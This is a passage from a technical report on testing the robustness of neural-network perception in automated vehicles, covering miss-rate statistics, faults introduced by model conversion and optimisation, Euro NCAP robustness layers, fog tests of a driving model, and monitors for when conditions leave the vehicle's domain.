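A pass mark stated as a miss rate is easier to connect to accidents, but checking it takes a lot of data. If a network detects every one of n independent pedestrians, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the network must detect about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss in each condition the claim covers. Thirty frames of the same pedestrian do not count as thirty independent pedestrians. Even if a network detected all 57 buses in Mahin and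 colleagues' night images, its true miss rate could still be 5 per cent.

Pavlitska and colleagues found that no existing standard fully covers the weaknesses of neural networks. ISO 26262 does not mention them. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a network missing a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most detailed guidance on machine learning in cars and recommends robustness testing, data augmentation and redundancy.

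### Testing the version that will run in the car

Engineers often train a network in one software framework, convert it to another, optimise it for speed, and compile it for the car's chip. The network's outputs should stay the same throughout, apart from small rounding differences.

*DeltaNN* (2023), from Rajan's group, tested how the labels and running time of three image-recognition models changed across 12 conversions between frameworks, three levels of compiler optimisation and four devices. The researchers ran the versions on the same photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. Some conversions produced faulty models, and some optimisations that made a model faster on powerful GPUs made it slower on weaker ones. The models and tools have since aged, so the results don't show how often such faults occur today, but the recommendation to test a model in the environment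 where it will run still holds.

Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) built *FetaFix*, a tool first called Fix-Con, to repair faulty model conversions. It compares the inputs, parameters and structure of the original and converted models, then corrects the differences that may explain a changed label. It located 755 possible faults and repaired 462 of them. It fully repaired 12 of 15 faulty conversions, so a developer who uses it still has to test the result.

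Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, which Rajan's web page calls DiTOS, turned to the optimiser. They examined the ONNX Optimizer, a tool for networks stored in ONNX, a common exchange format. It contains 47 passes, each of which rewrites the network in a particular way. One pass merges a convolution, which computes wx + b, with the normalisation that follows it. Normalisation subtracts a stored mean m, divides by a stored spread v, multiplies by g and adds h:

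g(wx + b − m)/v + h = (gw/v)x + [g(b − m)/v + h]

The right-hand side is a single convolution with new weights, so the merged network should produce the same output with less computation. In some models, however, the pass inserted several new operations instead of one merged convolution, and the output changed.

DiTOX runs the original and optimised versions on the same inputs. If their outputs differ, it applies the passes one at a time to find the one responsible. The default settings crashed the optimiser or produced an invalid model for 12 of 130 models. Optimisation changed the outputs of 34, including 28 of the 93 classifiers and 5 of the 30 models for detection or segmentation. Louloudakis and Rajan traced the problems to 15 faults, 14 of them previously unreported, and reported all 15 to the optimiser's developers.

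The top-ranked label never changed, so a developer who checked only that label would have missed that the boxes had moved. The optimised version of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, found almost the same objects as the original, but its boxes overlapped the original's by only 85 per cent on average. For example, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall might stand 40 metres from a camera mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road. If the whole difference were an upward shift of the box, a system that judged distance from the box's bottom edge would place the pedestrian 44 metres away. The tests compared each model with its original, not with the true positions, so they do not show which box was more accurate.

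Other groups have found similar problems. *SysNoise* tested more than 20 models, including object detectors, and found that tiny mismatches between the training and deployment systems add up to a meaningful difference. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) reports a fault in another compiler, ONNX-MLIR, in an operation that rearranges an image's pixels into channels. Given an input with values a to d in one channel and e to h in another, the operation should return a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h, but the compiled version returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h. Six of the eight values are in the wrong place, so the next layer applies its weights to the wrong values.

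A network hardened against fog needs another fog test after conversion, because in fog a small numerical error can be enough to change the top label. DiTOX may have found changes only among the lower-ranked labels because their scores tend to be close together, and fog can narrow the gap between the top scores too. None of these studies measured the effect of weather, so they don't show how often this happens. The case for repeating the fog test combines Louloudakis and Rajan's results with other groups' findings on weather. Louloudakis and Rajan themselves recommend looking beyond the top label and suggest running DiTOX automatically whenever the optimiser gains a new pass.

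### Testing the whole driving system

The complete vehicle should be tested as well as the network, because a wrong detection need not cause a wrong manoeuvre. A car that mistakes a van for a lorry will probably still brake. But a vehicle can also pass such a test by luck, for example because the network recovered just in time on that run. A test of the network alone shows how close the vehicle came to failing and which part to repair.

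Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, scores the complete vehicle. Its 2026 crash-avoidance protocol adds "robustness layers" to the standard tests, which are run in controlled conditions. Some layers test perception with darkness, glare, roadside clutter, rain, fog, dirt or ice. Others vary how the driver or the other vehicle behaves. The ratings cover driver assistance such as automatic braking, so a good score is not evidence that a car can drive itself.

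In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how some of the layers affect sensors. They fitted a production-grade camera and a long-range radar to a saloon car, had robots drive it on a test track, and compared the sensors' readings with satellite positions accurate to two centimetres. At night the camera detected the target car much less often and gave inaccurate readings of its distance and speed. When the target car's heading changed, the camera detected it less often beyond 100 metres. Neither condition had much effect on the radar.

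Perez and colleagues, one of whom works for Euro NCAP, conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software instead of buying better sensors. That conclusion does not extend to bad weather, because the track tests did not include rain or fog. Manufacturers generally demonstrate performance in those conditions with data from public roads. Perez and colleagues expect the untested conditions to have a significant effect.

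The radar result supports another objection to testing cameras alone, that other sensors may compensate. Radar emits its own signal, so it can detect a car that the camera misses at night, but it cannot read a stop sign or see the colour of a traffic light. Heavy rain impairs both lidar and cameras. In the *RESBev* tests, BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, still lost about a quarter of its score under corruption. An assessor should give credit for a second sensor only after testing the sensors together, with all of them exposed to the same weather.

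### Newer driving models

Most of the evidence comes from networks that output labels or boxes. Some newer systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. Results for YOLOv3 may be of little use in judging these models.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) tests one such model, Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,996 driving sequences and applied each of eight perturbations, including dense artificial fog and three strengths of sensor noise, to all the camera views at once. They measured how much the planned path worsened and whether the model's reasoning stayed consistent. The main conclusion, given in the paper's title, is that sensor perturbations expose "reasoning fragility". Newer models can therefore also have this problem, but results from one model and artificial fog do not show whether they cope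 better or worse than older ones.

The same steps apply to these models, but the scoring method has to change. The models may not produce bounding boxes to score, so the assessor has to judge the path, for instance by whether it keeps the car clear of a pedestrian. Conversion faults may also be distributed differently. In the DiTOX study, the optimiser barely affected most text models, but the study included only seven, and a driving model also contains a large network for processing images.

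### When conditions leave the domain

A car can leave its domain mid-journey, when fog thickens or the sun sets, so it needs a way to detect this. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* notes that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for monitoring while the vehicle is in use, but that it is hard to prove a monitor covers everything it should.

Disagreement between several networks is one possible warning sign. It would have worked in the simulated rainy night, when the five networks gave widely differing confidences, but not in another of the drives by Vassilev and colleagues, in clear weather, past a stop sign with altered colours and texture. About 32 metres from the sign, average confidence dropped to 0.15 and the networks agreed more closely than before, so a monitor looking for disagreement would have indicated lower risk even though the networks were all wrong. The survey describes a different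 approach as more promising, in which engineers surround the network with a simpler monitor and can prove a limit on the share of failures that monitor misses.

*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes, as future work, that the vehicle should then slow down and leave more distance to the car ahead. Slowing down helps when detection is late, since a car at 21 km/h could have stopped for the sign on the rainy night, but that speed would be dangerous on a motorway. A car with an attentive driver can hand over control if it gives enough notice, but a driverless car has to reach a safe stopping place using the same sensors that are failing. The limits of its domain therefore have to be set so that it reaches them while the network still works.
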